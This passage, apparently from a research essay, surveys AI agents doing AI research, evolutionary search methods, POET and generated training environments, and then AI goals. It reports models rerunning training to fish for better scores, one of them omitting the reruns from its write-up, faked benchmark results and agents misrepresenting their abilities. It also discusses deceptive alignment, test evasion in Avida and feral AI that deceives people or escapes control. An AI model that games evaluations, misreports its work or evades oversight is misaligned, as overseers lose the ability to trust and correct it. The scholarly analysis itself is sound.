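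OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing baseline, or 35% if one ignores that it made training much slower. This gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol did not mention its own in its write-up.

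By the time Epoch AI had finished, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models whose training data probably described SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after some bad results. Neither model matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Implementing a new method seems to be hard for these models even when they don't have to invent it.

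Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

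The agents did all the engineering without help. Their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers, but they dismissed these ideas on the basis of small, artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent. They regularly asked other AI systems to review their drafts and never got a recommendation to accept. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

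The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI's failure to use the available time and money is hard to attribute to the graders' taste.

These results do not establish that AI agents lack inventiveness in general. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 of its agents had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI said the agents shared partial results, built on the promising ones and reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours translating it into the proof-checking language Lean and verifying it. A proof checker can definitively establish whether each step is valid. In AI research, by contrast, one test of an idea can take days, and chance can make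 a useless method look good. Epoch AI's agents had the equivalent of 125 days on a single GPU, so they could run only a limited number of these noisy tests. In 2021, Byrnes made a similar point about slow trials, and it still seems to apply when the designer is a language model.

The models have also improved since these tests. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also finds fast progress in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Scores from mid-2026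 may therefore soon understate what models can do.

### Selection, knowledge or framing?

To test whether selection contributed to the successes above, researchers can remove it and draw the same number of proposals from the same language model. AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems without selection. Rui Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison, with nine language models and four design problems, in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design with Large Language Models*. They also found that evolutionary search did better than prompting a model on its own.

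Other comparisons are less favourable to evolutionary search. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025) separated the rule for choosing which solution to work on next from the model's instructions for improving it. An evolutionary rule did no better than always picking the best solution so far when the instructions came from AIDE, the ancestor of Weco's system. The choice of rule mattered more with better instructions. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple sampling methods matched or beat elaborate evolutionary systems in mathematics, agent design and machine-learning competitions. On the mathematical problems, the search space and the expert advice in the prompt mattered more than the search method.

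These findings are consistent with one another if selection helps more when good designs are rarer among the proposals. Almost every candidate in AutoML-Zero's space was useless, so blind sampling had almost no chance of success. In the spaces that people built for image recognition, most candidates were good, so selection added little. A language model makes good candidates more common because it seldom proposes nonsense. On one of Organon's tasks, placing models on computers, four search systems using the same language model reached exactly the same score, 20% above the best human result, so the method of selection made no difference on that task.

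A rough count of information also suggests that selection did only a small part of the design work. AIDE² made 99 decisions to keep or reject a rewrite and kept seven. Because most of the decisions were predictable rejections, they supplied only about 0.37 bits each, or 36 bits in total. That is less than five characters of ordinary computer text, whereas the final agent contains whole new procedures. The outer agent also had access to the grades and logs, but most of the content must have come from the language model's training. The rejected rewrites support this conclusion, since Srikanth and colleagues list ten typical ideas from them and match nine to published methods, including the separate populations of evolutionary computing.

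Even so, 36 well-chosen bits can be very valuable. Without the hidden grades, AIDE² would have accepted many rewrites that only looked like improvements, and Epoch AI's test shows what can happen when a model judges its own work. Xu and colleagues similarly found that in ASI-Evolve, the notes from human papers sped up the early rounds, while the rule for choosing which past designs to build on strongly affected how long progress continued.

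The language model's knowledge also seems to limit what these searches find. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post, discusses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One of the deepest contributions, an optimizer called Muon, came from human research and cut the training time by 21%. The post also describes an AI system that sped up a piece of GPU code by more than 15%. The experts who set that task called the system's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

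This may be changing. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, older models shortened the training of an image recognizer mostly by adjusting its schedule, but Fable 5 set a new record. When the company Prime Intellect had agents work on a version of the language-model contest, the successful changes were to the optimizer, the same part that Muon had improved. However, the agents started from a well-tuned script. They also knew that a better method existed, which helped considerably because it gave them a reason to keep searching.

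On present evidence, human framing is the hardest of the three to do without. Every clear success started from a working program and a score that people had chosen, and usually from a component whose purpose they had already decided. When Epoch AI asked for a new method, the gains were small, and when Kirgis and colleagues let the agents decide what would count as an answer, the research failed. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and the open-ended ones made only a few attempts. A fairer test would give the same model the same budget on one research problem, then remove the score, the starting program and the background reading one at a time.

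No one defined a problem for natural selection to solve. AutoML-Zero is still the experiment closest to that condition, and it got only as far as a two-layer neural network. Later systems went much further by starting from existing human knowledge. They are good evidence that automated search can speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence that search alone could have produced today's AI. They also do not show how a search could obtain suitable problems and scores without people writing them.

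## The environments that selection needs

The Earth and its inhabitants supplied the problems for natural selection, so nobody had to write them. Organisms lived in a physical world whose rules stayed the same, so an ability that worked once would usually work again. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution had this realistic world "for free". Rivals and predators also kept improving, which raised the standard a species had to meet. Each new kind of organism made new ways of life possible for others. In Clune's example, gazelles created an opportunity for cheetahs, which in turn became a home for microbes.

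Anyone who wants to evolve AI has to find substitutes for all this. A simulator or a set of tests can replace the physical world. Researchers often provide rivals through self-play, in which an agent competes against copies of itself and so always has an opponent of about its own strength. Self-play produced very strong players of Go and the video game Dota. But it supplies only new opponents, and new kinds of problem are much harder to supply. Clune points out that no amount of self-play would teach a Go program to drive or write poetry, because the board and the rules never change.

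### Sparse and deceptive scores

One problem with measuring intelligence and selecting for it directly is that the score is sparse, meaning that nearly all candidates get the same result and the search has no direction. Clune illustrates this with the example of giving IQ tests to bacteria, which he took from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two researchers in evolutionary computing.

In 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues measured the effect of a sparse score using Avida, a simulated world of computer programs that copy themselves. They rewarded programs that could compare two numbers digit by digit. None of 50 populations evolved this skill when it was the only one rewarded, but 23 of 50 did when simpler logical operations also earned rewards. This worked because the researchers knew which simpler operations might lead to the comparison, and nobody has equivalent knowledge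 of the steps to general intelligence.

A score can also be deceptive, meaning it favours changes that lead to a dead end. Stanley came across an example on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, he was breeding an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and he ended up with a sports car. A program that scored pictures by their resemblance to a car would probably have discarded the face. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the harder the goal, the less a score based on it can guide the search.

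### Searching for what is new

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed to ignore the goal altogether. Their method, novelty search, selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It then scores a new candidate x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, μ_1 to μ_k, in the archive and the current population:

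ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ_1) + … + dist(x, μ_k)] / k

Suppose a robot starts at the point (0, 0) in a maze whose exit is at (0, 6), but a wall just past (0, 4) blocks the direct route. The researchers describe each robot's behaviour by the place where it stops. Earlier robots stopped at (−1, 4), (1, 4) and (0, 3), all in the same dead end. With k = 2, two new robots score as follows:

| New robot stops at | Distance to exit | Novelty |
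| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 4), against the wall | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| (5, 1), outside the dead end | 7.1 | 5.2 |

In a maze, a search that rewards closeness to the exit favors a robot up against a wall near the exit over one that is farther away but has found a way around. Novelty search, which rewards new behavior, favors the second robot. Quanta Magazine reports that in one of Lehman and Stanley's maze tests, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness succeeded in 3 of 40.

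Novelty search works in a maze because there are few places for the robot to end up. Many different networks drive it into the same wall, and they all count as one behaviour. Once the search has used up the simple behaviours, only harder ones are left to find. In a richer world, it could find endless differences that don't matter, so someone has to choose which differences count. Novelty search also doesn't reward improvements to a behaviour it has already found.

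Quality-diversity algorithms divide behaviours or designs into groups and keep the best candidate in each. For example, a program might group robots by height and keep the fastest in each group. Suppose the best short robot walks at 1.0 metre a second, and a mutated offspring of the best tall robot is short and walks at 1.2. The offspring then becomes the best short robot, even though its ancestors succeeded in another group. Clune calls this goal switching and compares it with the invention of the microwave oven, which came from research on radar.

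These methods have solved some difficult problems. Clune and others built a large repertoire of walking styles for a six-legged robot, which could then adapt to serious damage in one or two minutes. Go-Explore saved each new situation it reached in a video game and later went back to explore from there. It beat the human world record at Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards. However, it trained in a simulator that could reliably return to a saved situation, which is not possible in the real world.

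Stanley, Lehman and Soros acknowledge in *Open-endedness* (2017) that both kinds of search stop producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many worthwhile ways to walk or get through a maze. To continue for longer, a search would also need new problems.

### Artificial worlds that ran dry

Researchers in artificial life hoped that a suitable world would keep producing problems by itself. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 instructions soon evolved, which had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts that could resist the parasites evolved next. Ray hadn't planned any of this, but the programs didn't keep growing more complex.

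Avida, a later world of the same kind, added rewards for particular operations, as in Lenski's experiment. Once its programs could perform all of them, they had little to gain from becoming more complex. Other worlds contained creatures with bodies. Stanley and colleagues write that one could watch these creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, but not much else of interest happened. One world, Geb, passed the highest level of a statistical test for open-ended evolution. It still fell far short of nature to observers, so the test may have missed something important.

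Many researchers blamed the worlds' simplicity and thought they needed more lifelike detail. Clune blames their fixed surroundings, in which only the inhabitants could change. Lehman and Stanley discuss a third view, from the biologist Michael Lynch and the artificial-life researcher Thomas Miconi, that selection itself can hold back complexity. It removes any design that isn't fit right away, including designs that might have led to more complex ones.

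Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions for open-ended evolution in 2014. An individual must do something non-trivial before it can reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that requirement, as trees did for giraffes. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world. Their size and complexity must have no limit in principle. Stanley has since relaxed the third condition. These explanations are hard to test against the old worlds, because the same world could be too simple, have fixed surroundings and run for too short a time.

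### POET

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, makes the surroundings change too. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that crosses obstacle courses from left to right. The walker earns points for moving forward efficiently and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. The program works as follows:

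1. It starts with flat ground and a walker controlled by a random neural network.
2. Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, the program can copy that course and alter the copy at random, for example by widening the gaps or raising the tree stumps.
3. It tries a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to the most unusual of the remaining courses. When there are more than 20 active courses, it retires the oldest.
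4. It trains each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy.
5. From time to time, it tests every walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Compared with a standard test, the courses that POET produced and solved had gaps at least twice as wide, taller stumps and much rougher ground. Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on each of five difficult courses that POET had solved. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. These walkers typically stopped in front of the first serious obstacle and stood still until time ran out, because trying to cross it usually meant falling. The score discouraged the attempts they needed to learn to cross, although it seemed a sensible way to reward walking.

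The walker also failed on the harder target courses when the obstacles grew step by step from flat ground, though it often managed the easier ones. In this comparison, it had as much training as POET had used.

One of POET's walkers learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where the copy kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand. When the copy returned to flat ground, it replaced the crouching walker and went on to score 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Someone designing lessons for flat ground would probably not include stumps. About half of the roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker in each run succeeded, and without copying walkers between courses, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

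This comparison favours POET because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET might never have reached a difficult course picked in advance. Their results show that a search without a fixed target can find solutions that a direct search can't, but not that it will find a solution to a given problem.

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) found that the original POET also produced hardly any useful new courses after about 20,000 rounds, because it could only vary the sizes of a few kinds of obstacle. They replaced this fixed list with a small neural network that calculates the height of the ground at each point. The network can grow, so the landscapes can become more intricate.

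The researchers also needed a way to tell whether a landscape was meaningfully new, so they ranked all the walkers by how well each did on it. A walker that lifts one leg high wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among tall stumps. If a landscape changes the ranking a lot, it probably poses a new kind of problem. This measure needed about 82% more computation than the earlier hand-made one, but it would work in almost any kind of environment.

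With these changes, POET was still inventing and solving new courses after 60,000 rounds, which took 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues expected that even this version would eventually run out of new things for a two-legged walker to do on an obstacle course. The walkers also tended to specialize in their own courses, so POET produced a growing collection of skills but no single walker that had them all, and none that learned new skills quickly.

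Clune wants a way of describing environments that is "Darwin Complete", his term for one that can express any possible environment. A neural network that generates everything a learner sees and hears could in theory do this. But he admits that there might then be too many possible environments to search, and that it might be better to stay within a simulator that follows real physics.

### Environments written by language models

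Language models make that search more manageable because they are trained on text about websites, shops, software and games, and can write programs that imitate them. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the resulting field. The environments are mostly for training other language models to act as agents. An agent might edit a program or use a web page, observe the result, and receive a reward if it completes the task.

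Li and colleagues argue that fixed collections of tasks suit such training badly, because a task that is too hard at first may soon become too easy. The formula in GRPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method mentioned earlier, shows why this matters. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt's reward, r_i, with the group's average reward, μ:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + δ)

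A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages attempt i. σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and A_i is zero, so the model learns nothing about the task. With eight attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of getting a mixture is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8:

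| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that eight attempts teach anything |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

When a task is so hard that every candidate fails, selection has no basis for favoring one over another. Giving bacteria an IQ test is an extreme example. Many newer systems therefore adjust the difficulty of their tasks as the agent improves, much as POET rejects courses that are too easy or too hard. Others add new kinds of environment so that the agent learns to handle more situations.

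Some environments are ordinary programs, often with tests that check the agent's work. These give reliable rewards, but each covers only the situations its code allows for. Others are world models, neural networks that predict what an agent would observe after each action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses language models as world models. A world model can respond to actions that no programmer thought of, but its responses may be wrong, and an agent that trains in it will learn from those too. Li and colleagues think combining the two kinds of environment is promising.

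The main question is whether the training helps elsewhere. SWE-smith (2025) automatically created about 50,000 bug-fixing tasks from 128 software projects and trained a model with 32 billion weights on a stronger model's successful attempts. The trained model fixed 40.2% of the real bugs in a standard test drawn from other projects, a record for an openly available model at the time. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained the agent Dreamer 4 entirely inside a world model learned from recordings of Minecraft. In the actual game, the agent sometimes found diamonds, which can take more than 20,000 actions.

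In both cases, though, the agents were tested on the kind of task they had trained for. There is less evidence about whether practice in one area improves performance in a very different one. DeepMind's automatically discovered learning rule did better on unfamiliar games when it was developed in a larger set of environments, which suggests that variety helps. Li and colleagues report that developers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but that there is much less research on measuring its diversity, complexity or realism. They call for research into how an agent's abilities grow with the number of environments. Without that research, developers can't predict how much new environments will help.

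### Does the world have to be realistic?

Some people think that general intelligence can evolve only in a world much like the one our ancestors lived in. Simple artificial worlds have failed to produce it, which seems to support this view. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards reasoning could be more efficient than a natural one, partly because natural selection also favored quick instinctive reactions and excellent eyesight, which a designer might not need. Theorem-proving programs already work in environments made only of symbols.

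The experiments with POET raise a doubt about this proposal. A designer who wanted to reward reasoning would probably write a series of gradually harder tests, but training of that kind failed even for walking. Wang and colleagues tried a second version, which raised the ground from flat to its full height in 50 small increments, and it did far worse than POET on the later courses. If gradually harder training can't teach a simulated walker to cross rough ground, it may not be enough for reasoning either. But a fixed formula produced that training, and a human teacher or a language model might have noticed that the walker was crouching and made it practise standing up.

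POET also succeeded in a crude two-dimensional world, where the alternatives failed under the same physics. Its advantage came from the variety of its courses and from moving walkers between them. Greater realism would not have provided either, since a realistic world can still be monotonous. Realism matters most for agents that will have to act in the physical world, such as robots. For mathematics, consistent rules and answers that the program can check matter more.

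Language models trained to solve mathematics problems have become very good at reasoning, as Shulman and Bostrom's proposal would suggest, but they had first been trained on a great deal of human writing about the real world. A course of artificial tasks is probably the better choice for improving a model that already has broad knowledge, but nobody has shown that it could produce a general intelligence from nothing.

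## What is selected for and what the agents come to pursue

Selection keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why it scores well. This causes little trouble when the products are simulated walkers or image recognizers, but when an outer loop produces agents that make plans, their goals matter a great deal. Those goals can differ from what was selected for. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet many people who understand reproduction well decide to have no children.

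### From human goals to AI goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this argument its usual form. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that do well by some objective. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, even though it keeps water in well, because its designer did all the searching. Training software is an optimizer, since it searches for good weights, and the network it finds may be one too. The score that the training process uses to choose networks is the base objective, O_base. If the network is an optimizer, the objective it uses to choose its actions is the mesa-objective, O_mesa.

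The search picks the weights θ that maximize

expected O_base(π_θ)

where π_θ is the network's behaviour, and the network picks that behaviour to maximize O_mesa. The mesa-objective therefore affects the score only through what the network does. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and earns a reward for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well. They differ only when they enter a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

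Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect a search to settle on substitutes of this kind. First, substitutes save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can just be careful. Second, early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw, so they would have needed an inborn model of genetics to care about their genes. The second reason applies less well to language models, because their training data includes a great deal about how developers train them and what people want from them.

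In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues describe the comparison with evolution as no more than "an evocative analogy". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI rely on it more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, the chapter uses evolution to warn anyone who expects selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way to produce friendly AI.

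On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of food. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but later people invented fast food and Oreos. What people pursued had always differed slightly from what was good for them, and new technology made the difference large. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way. On this view, good behaviour now is weak evidence of good behaviour later, so the prediction is hard to test in advance.

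### A lifetime as the better comparison

Critics reply that evolution adjusted people's values only indirectly, through genes. Genes build a brain with a way of learning and some built-in rewards, and each person's values then form during life. Training directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, so it resembles a person's learning more than it resembles evolution. There is also much more evidence about learning, since billions of people have grown up in different circumstances but our species evolved only once.

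The lifetime comparison is more reassuring. People mostly come to value the kinds of things they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not get rid of them after gaining enormous power. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept. They therefore did not vary in how much they cared about it, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary.

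Unlike natural selection, developers can choose examples and rewards with a particular character in mind, look inside the network, and retrain it when it misbehaves. Selective breeding may therefore be a better precedent. If careful and kind people bred humans for kindness and checked every generation, the descendants of the humans they bred would plausibly remain kind at levels of ability far above today's, though perhaps not at every level.

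These are good objections to treating the human case as a forecast, but the lifetime comparison has its own problems. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed someone they loved, so a learner's final values can differ from the reward that shaped them. Built-in rewards also matter, since a snake with human intelligence, raised in a human family, would probably not grow up with human values. Evolution tuned our rewards over an immense number of lives, and each failure harmed only a few individuals, whereas developers have to get an AI's rewards right in far fewer attempts.

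Inspection is also of limited help, because engineers still understand little of how a model's billions of weights produce its behaviour. Retraining corrects only the misbehaviour that someone notices. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a network with a different objective understands its training well enough to behave as its trainers want for the time being. This requires the network to have aims that last beyond its current task, and whether training produces such aims is one of the main points in dispute.

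### Ordinary training and a true outer loop

Human evolution is a closer precedent for an outer loop over designs than for ordinary gradient training. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "information funnel" for what Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. They expect it to favour compact designs, and a brain that plans toward a few simple objectives may be more compact than one with a ready-made response to every situation. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets each weight directly, but a search over architectures might have one because it must find a single way of building networks that works for every task.

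An outer loop can also select learners by a score they never observe. Those learners can only pursue things they do observe, as people pursue food and company. Designers can avoid this. The RL² networks, for example, received their past rewards as an input. But DeepMind's automatically discovered learning rule trains agents to make some predictions whose meaning nobody assigned, so it is harder to say what those agents are learning to care about, if anything.

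If selection penalizes running time, Hubinger and colleagues expect internal planners to be less likely, since planning is slow. But any planners that do arise are then more likely to pursue easy substitutes for the real objective, because working out what serves that objective also takes time.

Most of today's outer loops are a weaker match for evolution. AlphaEvolve and AIDE² rewrite code around a language model whose weights stay fixed, so any aims the agent has come mainly from the model's training and its instructions. A few dozen bits of selection could bring out a tendency the model already has, but could hardly specify new values. People can also read the code, which is how researchers caught the Darwin Gödel Machine's faked results. The argument from human goals is strongest for an outer loop that trains learners from scratch and selects among them. Pope expects the same design to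 repeat humanity's sudden cultural takeoff.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A search can go wrong even if its products have no goals, because the score may reward something its designer didn't intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases from other researchers. Simulated creatures selected for speed evolved tall bodies and fell over, which made them move fast for a moment. A program meant to repair a sorting routine made it return an empty list, which counted as sorted because nothing in it was out of order. Another evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave it full marks.

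Self-copying programs in Avida evolved something like deception. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, some programs began using their speed-boosting tricks only part of the time, so they sometimes passed the test. Mutants that happened to look slow during the test stayed in the population, so these behaviors spread without the programs understanding the test or wanting to survive it.

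Lo and Zhao prove a more general result about wrong targets. In their example, the best share of individuals choosing a certain action has risen from 40% to 60%. Suppose the evaluator rewards some other share, p̃. Measured against p̃, the agent improves exactly as fast as it would with a correct evaluator. But its true growth regret, the long-run growth it loses through the wrong behaviour, settles at a level R above zero, which is the loss for a lineage that follows p̃ exactly. Trying more variants speeds up the improvement against p̃ and gets the agent to R sooner, but it doesn't lower R.

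Natural selection can eventually correct the population, because it responds to actual offspring and not to the evaluator. If one individual in 10,000 already behaves correctly, its lineage takes roughly 9.2/R generations to make up half the population, where R is the loss of growth, which starts at 0.081.

| Evaluator's target | Loss of growth at that target | Generations until the correct lineage is half the population |
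| --- | --- | --- |
| 59% | 0.0002 | about 44,000 |
| 50% | 0.020 | about 450 |
| 30% | 0.192 | about 50 |

With a target of 30%, the agent ends up losing more than twice as much growth as it did at the start, even though its evaluation scores improve steadily. Selection corrects an error this large fairly quickly, but a small one can last for thousands of generations. Correction also depends on someone keeping the right behaviour while it scores poorly. A developer who deletes every low-scoring design may have nothing to go back to. The model reduces behaviour to a single number, so it can't show how often real evaluators are wrong, but it explains why a faster search doesn't fix the problem when they are.

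### Bred AI and feral AI

Some researchers fear that competition will select for dangerous AI even if nobody writes a flawed scoring function. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour, that it may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish. An AI that deceives people or resists being shut down may spread more widely than one that doesn't.

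In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. But dog breeding meets them too, and it produced animals that are mostly meek and obedient, because people kept aggressive dogs from breeding. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. At present, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and they usually want systems that are helpful and do as they are told.

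Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since an army could breed AI to kill just as people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger. They call this going feral, after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). In their breeder scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, and an AI spreads because it is good at spreading. Tierra is a small example of the latter, where parasites flourished although nobody had selected for parasitism.

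The dispute is mostly about how near the second kind of scenario is. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine moves towards it, and that open models, whose weights anyone can copy and modify, are already subject to something more like ecology than breeding. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that people wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks. He compares the users of open models to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops, each with different preferences. People are still doing the selecting, though some users may want harmful things.

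They also disagree about whether breeding can keep a more intelligent AI tame. Breeding cattle for milk did not make them harder to control, but Müller and colleagues expect selection for intelligence to make AI better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This example is weak, because a chess program has no information about people and can act only on the board. Boudry is right that greater ability doesn't by itself give an AI the goal of escaping. But breeders must be able to tell good candidates from bad ones, and a more capable agent can make that harder.

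Müller and colleagues add that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In reply to one version of this worry, Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But concealment may not need such a motive, since blind selection using a flawed test was enough to produce it in Ofria's programs. However, those programs already copied themselves, so the case is more like containing feral AI badly than breeding AI badly.

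In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can also fail because people will be able to test only an AI's outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, yet a billion uses would produce about a thousand disasters. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. They could do so more safely than AI developers can, because a rare fault in one dog could not harm many people.

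If some AI did go feral, Boudry would expect a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI helping to find and remove it. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues are more worried because AI and people would need some of the same resources, and because an organism can do great harm without much intelligence, as the rabies virus does. Their practical disagreement is still fairly narrow, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

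### Evidence from current models

In an experiment from October 2026, selection changed the behaviour of a current language model without changing its weights. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, with instructions rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew about the money or learned whether its answers were right.

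In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In another, mistakes had no penalty but each token of output cost one unit, so an agent could afford only 100 tokens per answer. In a third condition, the researchers removed and replaced two agents at random each round to test the effect of rewriting without selection.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
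| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. Accuracy collapsed, even though the market put no price on it, because this model usually gets long multiplications right only if it writes out its working. The cause was easy to find here, and a fine for mistakes would presumably have helped. Links between other traits may be much less obvious, so a market could ruin something valuable before anyone noticed.

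This result supports one part of Hendrycks's argument, that competition can produce bad behaviour nobody intended. It doesn't support the part about selfishness, since the agents became careless rather than power-hungry. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues that comes closer to supporting that part. Its agents bid against each other for contracts, rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results, and came to misrepresent their abilities to win. But each agent was revising its own strategy, so this was not selection across a population.

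Boudry thinks that apparent deception in language models is mostly imitation. Their training data contains countless stories about liars and rogue machines, and they continue such a story when a test sets one up. He also says that current models don't want anything beyond what people have programmed into them, and that companies retrain models that misbehave, so deception is a disadvantage. He takes newer models' better scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working. The scores are relevant evidence, but the tests mostly measure outward behaviour, so they can't show whether a model has learned the intended goal or only how to pass.

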